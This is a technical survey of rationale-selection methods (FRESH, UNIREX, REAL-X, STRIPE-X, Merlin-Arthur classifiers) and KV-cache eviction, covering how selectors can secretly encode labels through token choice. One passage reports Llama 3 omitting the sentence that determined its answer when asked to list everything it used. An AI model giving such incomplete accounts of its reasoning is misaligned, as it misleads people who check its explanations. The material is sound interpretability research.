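FRESH, the method introduced in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020), avoids joint training. It first trains an ordinary classifier on full texts and uses it only to score tokens, for example by attention weights or gradients. It then cuts each text down to a snippet, either the top-scoring tokens wherever they occur or the unbroken stretch with the highest total score. Finally, it trains a separate predictor on the snippets alone. New texts go through the same scoring and cutting before they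 reach the predictor.

The scores don't need to be faithful to the first classifier. If they are poor, the predictor gets a less useful snippet, but it still reads nothing else. Jain and colleagues can therefore use attention weights as scores. They consider it misleading to present these weights as an explanation, because by the time a model computes them, information mixing has spread each word's content to other tokens.

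Jain and colleagues tested FRESH on five datasets, using BERT and two of its variants. They also rebuilt Lei and colleagues' design with the same kind of network. The table shows F1 scores, averaged so that each label counts equally, and a perfect score is 1. For both designs, it gives the score of the best variant on each dataset.

| Dataset | Average length in tokens | Snippet | Full text | FRESH | Lei and colleagues' design |
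|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank (sentiment of a sentence) | 17 | 20% (about 3 tokens) | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| AGNews (topic of a news item) | 30 | 20% (6) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Evidence Inference (effect of a treatment, from abstracts) | 349 | 10% (35) | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Movies (sentiment of a film review) | 728 | 30% (218) | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| MultiRC (whether an answer about a passage is true) | 297 | 20% (59) | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

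FRESH loses almost no performance on film reviews, where the snippet has more than 200 tokens, and loses the most on single sentences, where the predictor gets only three. It was also much more stable than the older design, which used joint training. On the single sentences, five runs of FRESH with attention weights, differing only in their random starting point, scored between 0.80 and 0.82. Five runs of the older design scored between 0.47 and 0.84, so joint training could do better than FRESH, but not reliably.

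The partly open gates did worse than either, scoring at most 0.77 on any dataset. But Jain and colleagues didn't search for good settings for these gates. They also suspect that setting token vectors to zero disrupts a pretrained transformer, especially when its lower layers are kept fixed, as they were in these experiments.

Chan and colleagues later ran FRESH with another network and found much larger losses. Accuracy on the single sentences fell from 93.8% with the full text to 78.8%, and accuracy on a set of commonsense questions fell from 63.6% to 24.8%. A large part of the reason is probably that they averaged their results over selections from 1% to 50% of the text, and 1% of a short question is less than one word.

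### Reading everything and training the explanation

UNIREX, the framework that Chan and colleagues propose, keeps the accuracy by letting the answering model read the full text. A second component, the extractor, scores the tokens and highlights the top ones. The highlighted words are no longer all that the model reads, so the design gives up the guarantee and tries to achieve faithfulness through training. It minimises

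$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha_c\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}} + \alpha_s\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{suff}} + \alpha_p\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{plaus}}$$

The first term rewards correct answers, and the next two reward comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Those two terms each have a floor, so training can't keep improving the total by making the model perform ever worse without the highlighted words. The last term rewards the extractor for selecting the same words as human annotators.

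Chan and colleagues report an average gain of 32.9% over the strongest competing methods on five datasets, measured by a composite score that weights accuracy, faithfulness and plausibility equally. Each measure is rescaled so that the worst method in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1, so adding or dropping a competitor could change the gain. Among methods that didn't learn from human annotations, the lead was 9.2%.

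In the raw results on single sentences, UNIREX was as accurate as an ordinary classifier explained with integrated gradients, at 93.8%. Comprehensiveness rose from 0.119 to 0.319, sufficiency improved from 0.258 to 0.167, and agreement with human annotators rose from 0.50 to 0.86. On film reviews, UNIREX scored lower than one competitor on the faithfulness part of the composite (0.33 against 0.60), but higher overall because its selections were much closer to the human ones. It had learned to imitate those annotations, so its agreement with them is weak evidence of what the model relied on.

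The faithfulness scores also need careful interpretation when the extractor and the answering model are separate networks. The extractor learns only from human annotations, so it picks the words a person would highlight. The training terms for comprehensiveness and sufficiency adjust only the answering model, pushing it to depend on those words. The explanation therefore becomes more accurate partly because the model changes to fit it. This may be a good way to build a new model, but it can't explain one already in use.

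### Selectors built from larger networks

In *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that a more powerful network chose worse words. With Lei and colleagues' design, agreement with human annotators on the smell of beer fell from 44.9 out of 100 for a three-layer recurrent network to 32.0 for BERT. With a more recent design, it fell from 56.5 to 38.4.

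They attribute most of the problem to information mixing. By BERT's last layer, each token's vector contains so much information from the other tokens that the vectors in a sentence look alike, which makes it hard for the selector to distinguish a useful word from a comma. In three families of pretrained models, the vectors within a text were much less spread out at the final layer than at earlier ones. BERT also learned more from correlations between aspects. After training only on ratings for look, it predicted the ratings for smell and palate better than a recurrent network that predicted look equally well.

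Some of the selections made no sense. In 48% of the test reviews, the BERT version gave the right answer from a selection that contained at most a fifth of the words people had marked and was at least 30% punctuation, prepositions, articles and the like, so a correct answer doesn't show that the selection is sensible.

Yuan and colleagues propose using a transformer's earlier layers as the selector and its later layers as the predictor, discarding irrelevant tokens along the way. During training, they also use the full text to guide the predictor. They report agreement with annotators up to 17% higher than earlier methods that used pretrained models, and up to 9% higher than methods that used recurrent networks. In their formula, the selection is the input text with the unselected words masked. If the predictor instead used the vectors from the earlier layers, it would receive information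 about the masked words, a problem that affects any method of pruning tokens inside a transformer.

These models are small by current standards. The version of BERT in their main experiments has 110 million parameters, about a seventieth as many as the smallest model in Alfageeh and colleagues' experiment on shortening prompts. The select-then-predict models described so far also output a label, a rating or a vector for finding similar texts, rather than a written answer. A model that writes paragraphs would need either one selection for the whole answer or a new one for every token it generates. FRESH looks easiest to adapt because its predictor can be any model. A large language model could read the snippets without further training, though it is unclear how well it would answer from three words.

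### What "faithful by construction" covers

The predictor does answer from only the tokens shown, because hidden words never enter its computation. This doesn't depend on a choice of filler or threshold, as the results of a search do. But the selection doesn't show how the predictor used those tokens. Chan and colleagues tested a select-then-predict model called A2R, which they had also trained on human annotations. It labelled the sentence "bad beyond belief and ridiculous beyond description" as positive, even though it had selected much the same words as the annotators. The selection was faithful but didn't explain the mistake. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this limit for FRESH, and add that their method doesn't readily explain why it selected a particular snippet.

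The guarantee is weaker for the system as a whole. Suppose the selector keeps only "superb" and the predictor answers "positive". If we delete "superb" from the review and rerun both parts, the selector may well choose "wonderful" instead, leaving the answer unchanged. The predictor used "superb", but the system didn't rely on it in the counterfactual sense. This is why Chan and colleagues say such models can guarantee sufficiency but not comprehensiveness.

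Hidden words can affect the answer too, because the selector reads them. For example, if a review calls the cast superb and the plot dreadful, a selector might show "superb" when the last line recommends the film and "dreadful" when it doesn't. The last line would then decide the answer without appearing in the selection. In the extreme case, the selector computes the answer itself and encodes it in its choice of tokens.

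The guarantee also does not extend to a different model that reads the full text. FRESH starts by training such a model, but the snippets can't be assumed to show the reasons for that model's decisions, because the predictor is a separate network trained on different data. On single sentences, the full-text model scored 0.90 and the predictor 0.81, so the full-text model was presumably using words that the snippets left out. A company that wanted this guarantee for a classifier it already runs would have to replace the classifier and accept the lower score, or go back to masking words in the original.

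## Can the choice of tokens give away the answer by itself?

A selection can convey the answer through which token was chosen, regardless of the token's meaning. Researchers call this encoding. For example, a selector could read a whole film review, classify it, and pass on only the first token if the review is positive or only the last if it is negative. The predictor might then receive "The" from one review and a full stop from another, and it would soon learn which verdict each stands for. It would be right whenever the selector is, but a person who sees "The" highlighted would learn nothing about why the review counts as positive.

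Hiding the positions of the tokens wouldn't solve the problem. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, give the example of a selector that shows a full stop for positive texts and a comma for negative ones. Most reviews contain both, so the selector can nearly always find the mark it needs. Measuring sufficiency doesn't reveal this, because the predictor needs only that token.

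### Why training can favour a code

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that a common way of training these models favours such codes. They studied joint training with a penalty for each selected feature (a token in a text, or a pixel in an image). If the input fully determines the label and there are no more classes than features, the best possible solution selects at most one feature from each input.

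The proof counts the signals available to the selector. The predictor can see which of the $D$ features are visible, so each pattern of visible and hidden features can carry a message. If the selector keeps at most $n$ features, the number of patterns is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n} \binom{D}{i}$$

With $n = 1$ this comes to $D + 1$, one for each feature plus the empty selection. A text of 20 tokens has 21 possible patterns, and a film review needs only two, one for each label. Because the input determines the label, the selector can work it out and reveal the feature that stands for it. The predictor can then identify the label from that selection with complete certainty. Selecting two or more features can't improve the prediction and incurs a larger penalty, so the best solution never does so.

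The lemma describes the best solution, which training may not find. It also doesn't prove that the single feature is meaningless. If "superb" appeared in every positive review and no negative one, showing it would satisfy the objective as well as showing "The" would, but no better.

Jethani and colleagues extend the argument to uncertain labels, where each pattern of selected words can stand for a different set of probabilities. The same argument applies to ratings. In a 145-word beer review, there are 146 ways to select at most one word, enough to convey a rating between 0 and 1 to within 0.004. Lei and colleagues' extra penalty for scattered selections wouldn't prevent this, since it barely affects a selection of one word.

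In the best-known demonstration, which used images, Jethani and colleagues trained L2X, an earlier method that fixes the number of selected features in advance, to recognise handwritten digits from one pixel out of 784. It was right 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a network that saw the whole image. The evidence for text is less direct. Yuan and colleagues got punctuation-heavy selections from BERT that look like encoding, but they mainly attributed them to information mixing.

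### Leaving out what decides which words matter

A selection can also encode information when everything in it is relevant. Jethani and colleagues describe a model that predicts whether patients with chest pain will die. Troponin in the blood indicates injury to the heart. If the level is abnormal, images of the heart best predict the patient's outcome, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can use the troponin level to choose which image to show, then leave out the blood test. The type of image then determines which rule the predictor applies. A doctor who sees the selection would not know that troponin was used.

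Jethani and colleagues call troponin a control-flow feature because it only determines which other features matter. They prove in their second lemma that the best solution leaves such features out, provided that each branch of the decision uses a different set of features. Their proof compares a selector that shows everything relevant with one that omits the control-flow features. Both allow equally good predictions, because the set of visible features identifies the branch, but the second selector is penalized for fewer features.

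Jethani and colleagues tested this on artificial data with eleven features, where the eleventh controlled which of the others determined the label. According to the lemma, a perfectly trained model would never select the eleventh feature. L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases, depending on the dataset, and a similar method called INVASE in 38% to 47%. They attribute these selections to incomplete training and, for L2X, to the requirement to select a fixed number of features, which was sometimes more than it needed.

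### Defining encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, cover all these cases with one definition. Let $v$ be the positions that the selector chose, $a$ the tokens at those positions and $y$ the label. The selection encodes if, for some selections that actually occur,

$$P(y \mid x_v = a,\ \text{the selector chose } v) \neq P(y \mid x_v = a)$$

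The right-hand side is what a person could infer from the tokens alone. The left-hand side also takes into account that the selector picked them. Suppose half of all reviews starting with "The" are positive. A review that starts with "The" then has a 0.5 probability of being positive, but this rises to 1 once we know that our cheating selector picked "The".

A selector that always shows the first word doesn't encode, because its choice never varies, but it is also useless. The absence of encoding therefore doesn't make a selection good. It only guarantees that the visible tokens contain all the information about the label that the selection conveys. The label in the formula can be either the correct one or the model's own answer, and Puli and colleagues complain that researchers often don't clearly distinguish the two.

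The definition also covers selections that look sensible. In one of Puli and colleagues' examples, a reviewer had a "terrible" day and saw a film that was "not great". A selector can infer from "not great" that the review is negative, then show "terrible", which is the stronger sign of a negative review when seen alone. A person would probably accept "terrible" as the reason, although it describes the reviewer's day rather than the film.

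### Training on random selections

Jethani and colleagues' REAL-X keeps the predictor from learning a code. It trains the predictor on inputs in which each feature has a 50% chance of being hidden, regardless of what the selector would choose, so the predictor learns what any set of features normally indicates about the label. The selector then learns to pick features that let this predictor answer accurately. Picking "The" gives the predictor no evidence for "positive".

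EVAL-X uses the same idea as a test. Researchers train a separate evaluator on random selections, give it the tokens or pixels that another method selected, and check whether its accuracy falls. An evaluator retrained on the method's own selections wouldn't work for this test, because the evaluator could learn the code. The table shows the results for handwritten digits. BASE-X is a version of REAL-X with joint training, built for comparison.

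| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X (one pixel) | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Random guessing among ten digits would be right about 10% of the time, so the pixel L2X selected contained almost no usable information. REAL-X also selected the control-flow feature every time in the artificial data.

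The remedy assumes that one network can learn what every possible selection indicates. With eleven features, Jethani and colleagues could check this by training 2,048 separate models, one for each selection, and the results were close to those of EVAL-X. Text is harder because the evaluator is hardly ever trained on the very short selections people most want to see. In a text of 20 tokens, hiding tokens at random leaves at most one visible about once in 50,000 tries.

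Jethani and colleagues didn't test either method on text, but Hsia and colleagues tried EVAL-X on film reviews, using BERT. They built a selector that cheats on purpose by taking the label a classifier has already predicted and showing the words in the review that are most typical of that label in the training data. The classifier was right 92.5% of the time, and they counted the cheating as detected if accuracy under EVAL-X was more than ten points lower. This happened when the selector showed one word (61.5%) or five (77.6%), but not ten (83.7%) or a hundred (92.4%).

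Unlike "The", a word like "superb" is evidence of a positive review no matter how it was chosen. But in a mixed review, the cheating selector would show only the words that agree with the verdict. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that when a method knows the correct label, its selection can predict that label better than the full input does. For example, a reader would be unsure about a review with three compliments and three complaints, but would find it clearly positive if shown only the compliments. EVAL-X therefore seems better at detecting meaningless codes than one-sided evidence.

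### Why short selections still encode

Puli and colleagues proved that a selection with the best possible EVAL-X score can't encode, but a limit on the selection's length may make that score unattainable. Their example amounts to three fair coins, $a$, $b$ and $c$, where $c$ is a control-flow feature, like troponin. The label matches $a$ 90% of the time if $c$ lands heads, and matches $b$ 90% of the time if $c$ lands tails.

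Suppose the selector may show only one coin. If it always shows $a$, it doesn't encode, and the label matches the visible coin 70% of the time (the average of 90% and 50%). If it shows whichever coin the label depends on, its choice reveals $c$, and the label matches 90% of the time. The evaluator gives a match a probability of 0.7 in both cases, because its prediction doesn't take into account how the coin was selected. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label is −0.61 for the selector that always shows $a$ and −0.44 for the one that encodes. Showing $c$ together with the relevant coin would score −0.33 without encoding, but the selector may show only one coin.

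When Puli and colleagues restricted REAL-X to one feature, it behaved like the encoding selector on at least 80% of inputs in simulated data and on all the images of cats and dogs. REAL-X's earlier success with control-flow features therefore doesn't carry over to very short selections.

Their own test, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[I(E_v;\, y \mid x_v = a)\big]$$

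Here $E_v$ indicates whether the selector chose the positions $v$, and $I$ measures how much this adds to what the visible tokens reveal about the label. The penalty is zero only if the selection doesn't encode. With a large enough $\alpha$, every selection method that encodes scores below every method that doesn't. For two equally common labels, constant 50:50 guesses would score −0.69, and a lower score is a sign of encoding. This assumes that the networks used to calculate the score estimate the probabilities accurately, and Puli and colleagues warn that errors in these estimates can cause a method to be misclassified.

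They applied the test to text by asking Llama 3, a language model from 2024, to label short artificial reviews and select the important words. Each review described the writer's day with one adjective and a film with another. A second sentence either left the adjectives as they were or told the reader to swap them. The prompt asked for every word the model based its selection on. When the day was "resplendent" and the film was "hollow", the model selected only "hollow" if there was no swap and only "resplendent" if there was. In more than 70% of cases, it selected the correct adjective but not the sentence that determined which adjective was correct.

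The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, well below the threshold. It depends on the weight of 20 that Puli and colleagues gave the penalty, but the omissions are easy to see without the score. They tested one model on reviews built from a template, so the 70% isn't an estimate for ordinary text. The result still shows that asking a model to list everything it used doesn't guarantee a complete list.

### Choosing tokens without looking at the rest

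Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, prevent encoding by restricting what the selector can read. They prove that a selection reveals nothing about the label or the hidden features, beyond what the visible ones already indicate, if and only if the probability of making it depends only on the visible features. The selector that shows "The" breaks this rule, because its selection changes when we keep "The" but turn the rest of the review from praise into complaints.

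Their method, sequential unmasking, follows the rule by revealing features in steps:

1. Hide everything and choose what to reveal first, using the same probabilities for every input.
2. Read what is now visible, and use only that to decide whether to stop or what to reveal next.
3. Keep every revealed feature visible, and pass them all to the predictor at the end.

Hidden inputs can't influence this kind of selector's choices, because it has never read them. For example, it has to reveal the troponin blood test before it can use the result to choose an image. On artificial data similar to Jethani and colleagues', the method always selected the control-flow feature.

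For a small problem with ten binary features, Oosterhuis and colleagues also calculated the best results that any selector could achieve without giving away hidden information. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and a fourth method, TabNet, all exceeded this limit, so their selections must have given away some of that information. TabNet predicted perfectly from only two features, although the label depended on all ten.

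To guarantee that its choices reveal nothing beyond the tokens it shows, a selector must make its first choice without using the text. If it may show only one token, and the words in a text can occur in any combination, its choice can't depend on the text at all. By this standard, even a selector that picks "superb" as the strongest word in a review gives something away, because it would have picked a stronger word if there had been one. Nearly every selector that reads the full text must therefore convey some hidden information, and it is probably more useful to ask how much it conveys than whether it does.

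Oosterhuis and colleagues' main experiments used artificial data and small images, where the method worked well. For example, it recognised a pair of trousers from two patches of nine pixels each. Text may be harder, because a given pixel or blood test means roughly the same thing in every input, while the fifth word of a review could be anything. A selector that has to choose tokens before seeing them would probably pick more uninformative ones in text, and revealing 50 tokens one at a time would take 50 runs of the selector.

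### Selecting against an opponent

Another remedy lets the selector read the whole input but discourages it from signalling the answer through its choice of tokens. In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) train a predictor, Arthur, with two selectors. Merlin picks features that help Arthur find the right class, and Morgana picks features that mislead him. Arthur isn't told which selector chose the features, and he may answer "don't know".

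If Merlin shows "The" for positive reviews and a full stop for negative ones, Morgana can take a positive review and show its full stop. Arthur does best to answer "don't know" to both tokens, so the code no longer helps Merlin, who has to find words that Morgana can't find in reviews of the opposite kind. "Superb" may not qualify because some negative reviews contain it.

Two rates on test data measure success. Completeness is how often Arthur is right about Merlin's selections, and soundness is how often Morgana fails to make him name the wrong class. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that if the best Arthur fails on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the inputs against the strongest Morgana, then Merlin's features fully determine the class on a set of inputs covering at least $1 - \epsilon$ of the data.

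The guarantee applies only within that set. In their example, one class has six images that each show a different fish and a seventh that shows six pieces of fruit. The other class has six images that each show one of those pieces of fruit and a seventh that shows all six fish. Merlin can signal the first class with a fish and the second with a piece of fruit, and this fails only on the two images that show six objects, or one in seven of all the images. But each fish appears once in each class, so a particular fish is no evidence for either class. Long texts may cause the same difficulty, since a long review usually contains words typical of both verdicts. Wäldchen and colleagues give a more general bound that accounts for this, but it weakens as the imbalance grows.

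The bounds also depend on how strong Morgana is compared with Merlin, because a weak Morgana would make any code look safe. They cover only two classes, as *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), which builds on them, points out. Wäldchen and colleagues tested their bounds on handwritten digits. They report that Chang and colleagues had earlier trained a similar game on large text datasets without instability, although the theory behind it assumed that features occur independently, which words don't.

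In *Bounding Hallucinations*, Parcalabescu describes how the AI company Aleph Alpha adapted the game to language models that answer questions from documents. In one example, a buyer reports a defect after 15 working days, but the contract allows only 10. Merlin keeps the clause with the deadline. Morgana hides that clause but leaves the rule that notice must be in writing, which the buyer followed. The model has to answer the question when given Merlin's selection, and say that the document doesn't settle it when given Morgana's. Both selectors find the important sentences by hiding sentences one at a time.

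On five sets of questions, this reduced wrong answers from insufficient documents by 18 to 20 percentage points compared with ordinary training, according to the company's own figures. Completeness and soundness also give a lower bound on how much of the answer came from the document. At a combined error rate of 5%, the bound is 0.71 bits out of a possible 1. It applies to the model's use of the document as a whole, so it doesn't guarantee that the model relied on a particular highlighted sentence.

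## Which tokens do language models keep in memory as they write?

Eviction chooses which tokens to keep in order to save memory and time. Any explanation is a by-product, whereas a select-then-predict model chooses tokens so that a person can see them. *KVpop* (Hauzenberger, Schmidinger and colleagues, 2026) measured how much memory Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, used while writing long texts. With a full KV cache, memory use rose from 18 GB at 16,000 tokens to 36 GB at 131,000. With a limited cache, it ended at 19 GB. A smaller cache also makes the model faster, because fetching stored keys and values often takes longer than computing with them. *Cache What Lasts* (Bui, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) limited the cache to 1,024 entries and nearly doubled the writing speed on a context of about 32,000 tokens, from 68 to 130 tokens per second.

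An evicting system leaves an exact record of what it deleted and when, without extra runs of the model. A system that can store only a few hundred entries also has to keep useful ones to work. Researchers therefore offer the retained tokens as a way to examine the model's decisions. Bui and colleagues, for example, describe their token scores as a tool for finding out what different parts of a model do.

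The record consists of many separate lists of entries. Each layer of a transformer runs attention several times in parallel, in units called heads. In many recent models a few heads share one set of keys and values, and from here on "head" means such a set. Each head has its own list, which can retain different tokens from the others. In *Make Each Token Count*, Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied a model with 36 layers and eight such heads in each, which makes 288 lists for the same text.

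### Rules based on attention

The simplest rule, StreamingLLM, keeps the first few tokens and a window of recent ones, and deletes everything in between. The first tokens stay because many heads give them a lot of attention regardless of their content. H2O adds up the attention each token has received so far and keeps the tokens with the highest totals. SnapKV averages the attention from a window of recent tokens and smooths the result. None of these rules requires training.

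StreamingLLM keeps the same positions in any text, so we can't learn anything about content from its selection. SnapKV and H2O do select tokens based on the text, but they use past attention to predict future attention. A model may not attend to a number from the first line of a puzzle for a thousand tokens, then need it to find the answer. Qwen3-4B solved 96% of the shorter problems in a number puzzle called Countdown with its full cache. Bui and colleagues report that with 2,048 entries per head, it solved 57% under SnapKV, 12% under H2O and 7% under StreamingLLM.

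Attention weights also leave out the values they multiply. A token with a weight of 0.02 and a value of length 10 contributes more than one with a weight of 0.10 and a value of length 1. Mai and Kim (2026), in *Reformulating KV Cache Eviction Problem for Long-Context LLM Inference*, plotted both quantities for a short stretch of text in a 7-billion-parameter model and found tokens with large values but small weights. They also note that a token can rank first in its head and still barely affect the layer's output if that head contributes little.

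Their own rule multiplies the two quantities and compares tokens across the whole model. With an average of 128 entries per head, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 45.2 on 16 long-text tasks, compared with 42.3 with SnapKV and 49.5 with the full cache. Part of the gain may come from sharing memory among heads, which SnapKV doesn't do. Still, a display of the most attended tokens seems likely to miss some that matter.

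### Letting later tokens decide

Dynamic Context Pruning, the method that Anagnostidis and colleagues applied to GPT-2, learns what to drop. In each layer, every token gets two additional short vectors, an interaction query $q$ and an interaction key $k$. Each new token $n$ uses them to score each earlier token $j$:

$$\bar{I}_{n,j} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{q_n^{\top} k_j}{\sqrt{r}} + \beta\right)$$

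Here $r$ is the length of the short vectors (64 in the experiments), $\beta$ is a learned constant for the layer, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The score that counts when the model reaches token $k$ is the product of all the scores that token $j$ has received by then:

$$I_{k,j} = \prod_{n=j+1}^{k} \bar{I}_{n,j}$$

Because the scores are multiplied, a dropped token stays dropped. Suppose the four tokens after "superb" give it scores of 1, 1, 0 and 1. The running product is 1, 1, 0, 0, so the fourth token can't bring the word back. The layer adds the log of this product, $\log I_{k,j}$, to the usual attention score before the softmax. This adds nothing when the product is 1 and minus infinity when it is 0, so a dropped token gets a weight of zero. After training, the software can delete the dropped token's entry.

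Like the hard gates of a select-then-predict model, these all-or-nothing choices provide no gradient. Anagnostidis and colleagues therefore start with a smooth $\sigma$ and sharpen it during training until nearly every score is 0 or 1. When the model is in use, they replace $\sigma$ with a step function, so the model drops a token as soon as the expression in brackets is negative.

Nothing so far gives the model a reason to drop anything, so the training objective charges for every connection that stays open:

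$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{lm}} + \gamma\, \frac{2}{L\,n(n-1)} \sum_{\ell}\sum_{j<k} I^{\ell}_{k,j}$$

The first term is the ordinary penalty for predicting the next token badly. The second is $\gamma$ times the average score over all pairs of tokens in all $L$ layers, for a text of $n$ tokens. Dropping a token early reduces the second term more than dropping it late, because every later pair that includes the token then adds nothing. Different layers can drop different tokens because each has its own interaction vectors and constant.

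With 1,000 tokens of context, the smallest GPT-2 dropped 80.35% of them. Its perplexity differed by only 0.085 from that of a version that had the same additional training but kept every token. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a value of 20 is as bad as guessing among 20 equally likely tokens. But the training changed the whole model, not just the new vectors. When Anagnostidis and colleagues froze the original parameters and trained only the new vectors, perplexity was 9.285 higher on average for the same share of dropped tokens. GPT-2 therefore had to learn to work with so few tokens. The tokens it kept are evidence about the retrained model, and the original probably used more of its context.

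To see what the model had learned to drop from memory, Anagnostidis and colleagues tracked it as it wrote a text. In the fifth layer, most drops happened when the model reached a punctuation mark. The researchers take this as a sign that details inside a sentence matter less once it is complete. The punctuation mark triggered the drops but wasn't necessarily among the dropped tokens, so the result tells us more about when this layer drops tokens than about which tokens matter. In other layers, different kinds of tokens triggered the drops, and the middle layers typically dropped more than the first and last ones.

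In another example, the researchers joined paragraphs about Lebanon, motorcycles and a Greek dance tune. Several layers, most clearly the seventh to the tenth, dropped most of the earlier text when the subject changed. The researchers also checked whether the dropped tokens were just redundant. Tokens whose keys closely resembled another token's key were dropped, but so were tokens with no close match.

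### Scoring each token when it arrives

TRIM-KV, a method by Bui and colleagues, scores each token when it enters the cache. A small network in each layer, the retention gate, takes the token's vector and produces a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1 for each head. The score becomes $\beta^a$ after $a$ further tokens. When a head's list exceeds its limit, the system deletes the entry with the lowest score.

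Suppose a head holds a token with $\beta = 0.999$ that is 1,000 tokens old and one with $\beta = 0.99$ that is 50 tokens old. Their scores are 0.37 and 0.61, so the head would drop the older one first. If both survive another 100 tokens, their scores fall to 0.33 and 0.22, and the head would drop the newer one first. Only age changes the scores. If a film review opens with a sentence about the cast and later turns out to hinge on the cast, that sentence's score still can't rise. In Dynamic Context Pruning, by contrast, later tokens determine which earlier ones are dropped.

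The model's own parameters stay frozen while the gates learn. During training, attention weights are proportional to $\beta_i^{\,t-i}\exp(q_t^{\top} k_i)$, so a token fades gradually instead of vanishing. The gates have to keep the output close to that of the original model, a technique known as distillation, while also predicting the training text. A third term limits the memory:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cap}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{t}\max\Big(0,\; \sum_{i=1}^{t}\beta_i^{\,t-i} - M\Big)$$

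The inner sum is a soft count of the tokens still in memory at step $t$. The penalty applies only when this count exceeds the target $M$, which was 256 in the mathematics experiments. After training, the model returns to ordinary attention, and the scores only determine which tokens are deleted.

On AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B got 75.8% right with its cache limited to 4,096 entries per head and 65.5% with its full cache. The extra training in predicting mathematical text can't explain all of this gain, because the model still got 72.5% right with gates trained without that part of the objective.

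The follow-up study by Bui and colleagues attributes such gains to reducing what it calls attention dilution. Because attention weights sum to one, every irrelevant token takes a small share. If a useful token has a raw attention score 3 points higher than each of 1,000 irrelevant ones, it gets only about 2% of the weight. With 100 irrelevant tokens left, it gets about 17%.

If this explanation is right, the deleted tokens had been affecting the full-cache model's answers by drawing attention away from better evidence. That model therefore relied on them in the counterfactual sense, and a display of the retained tokens would leave out these causes of its mistakes.

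TRIM-KV doesn't always match the full cache. Bui and colleagues also trained gates on general long texts and tested them on inputs of up to about 128,000 tokens, again with 4,096 entries per head:

| Task | Full cache | TRIM-KV | SnapKV | StreamingLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 20.5 | 23.6 | 10.0 | 5.7 |
| Summaries | 36.5 | 34.0 | 27.9 | 29.2 |
| Multi-step retrieval | 49.6 | 49.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
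| Finding code in a repository | 53.9 | 3.9 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Key-value retrieval | 66.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 |

In the last task, the model has to look up the value for a given key in a long list of arbitrary pairs. (These keys and values are part of the text, not the ones used in attention.) The cache is too small to hold every pair, and the system has to shrink it before the question arrives, when no pair looks more useful than any other. The full-cache model answers two-thirds of these questions correctly by using a pair that the gates could not have identified in advance. The retained tokens usually don't include that pair, so treating them as the model's evidence would be misleading.

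### What single heads keep

The gates' scores in Qwen3-4B, averaged over all heads, were high for words that matter to the task. In the example, a problem about a woman who walks to a coffee shop, the tokens with the highest averages included "walk", "shop", "minutes" and the second half of "kilometer". Spaces and punctuation had low averages. Bui and colleagues note that this fits human intuition, which makes it evidence of plausibility.

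The individual heads look quite different. Bui and colleagues show what some of them still held after the model had solved this problem with 256 entries per head:

| Layer and head | What the head mostly kept |
|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 5 | Function words and fillers such as "wait" and "let" |
| Layer 6, head 4 | The most recent tokens |
| Layer 9, head 7 | The text of the problem |
| Layer 27, head 2 | Full stops |
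| Layer 32, head 2 | Numbers and mathematical operators |

One head kept little except full stops, which may store summaries of the sentences before them, but judging by the averages alone, the model would appear not to use punctuation. A token can also get a middling average either because half of the heads score it highly and the other half don't, or because they all give it a middling score, and the highlighted text would look the same in both cases.

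A more basic problem with averaging these scores is that the gates for different heads have separate final steps, so a score of 0.99 may put a token near the top in one head and near the bottom in another. Bui and colleagues write in the follow-up study that scores from such gates are "only locally meaningful". Eviction is unaffected because it only compares tokens on the same head's list, but an average over 288 lists has no clear meaning.

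The follow-up gives all gates the same final step, which puts their scores on a common scale so the system can compare all entries when allocating one pool of memory. With memory for an average of 256 entries per head, this version scored 51.6% on a set of visual mathematics problems, compared with 40.1% without the shared step and 48.7% with the full cache. In Bui and colleagues' example, a few heads, many of them in the middle layers, used most of the memory. The system deleted most of the tokens describing the image but kept the markers for the image's beginning and end in many heads.

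### Training on future attention

Hauzenberger and colleagues built KVpop around a different idea of usefulness. Every head always keeps the first 4 tokens and the latest 256. As a token leaves this recent window, it has to compete for one of the remaining places. The system learns to judge it by the average attention it will get from then on:

$$m_t = \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{d=t+w}^{S-1} p_{d\to t}$$

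Here $p_{d\to t}$ is the attention weight from a later token $d$ to token $t$, $w$ is the length of the recent window, $S$ is the length of the training text and $N_t$ is the number of later tokens in the sum. The software can calculate this quantity during training because the later tokens are available. It then ranks the tokens, selects which ones to keep, and trains a small scoring network to make the same selection without the later tokens.

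A token's score isn't needed until the token leaves the window, so one version of the scoring network waits for the next 256 tokens and takes them into account. In this version, a sentence about the cast could affect the score of "superb" if it appeared within the 256 tokens after that word. Waiting raised the accuracy of next-token prediction by only 0.2 percentage points.

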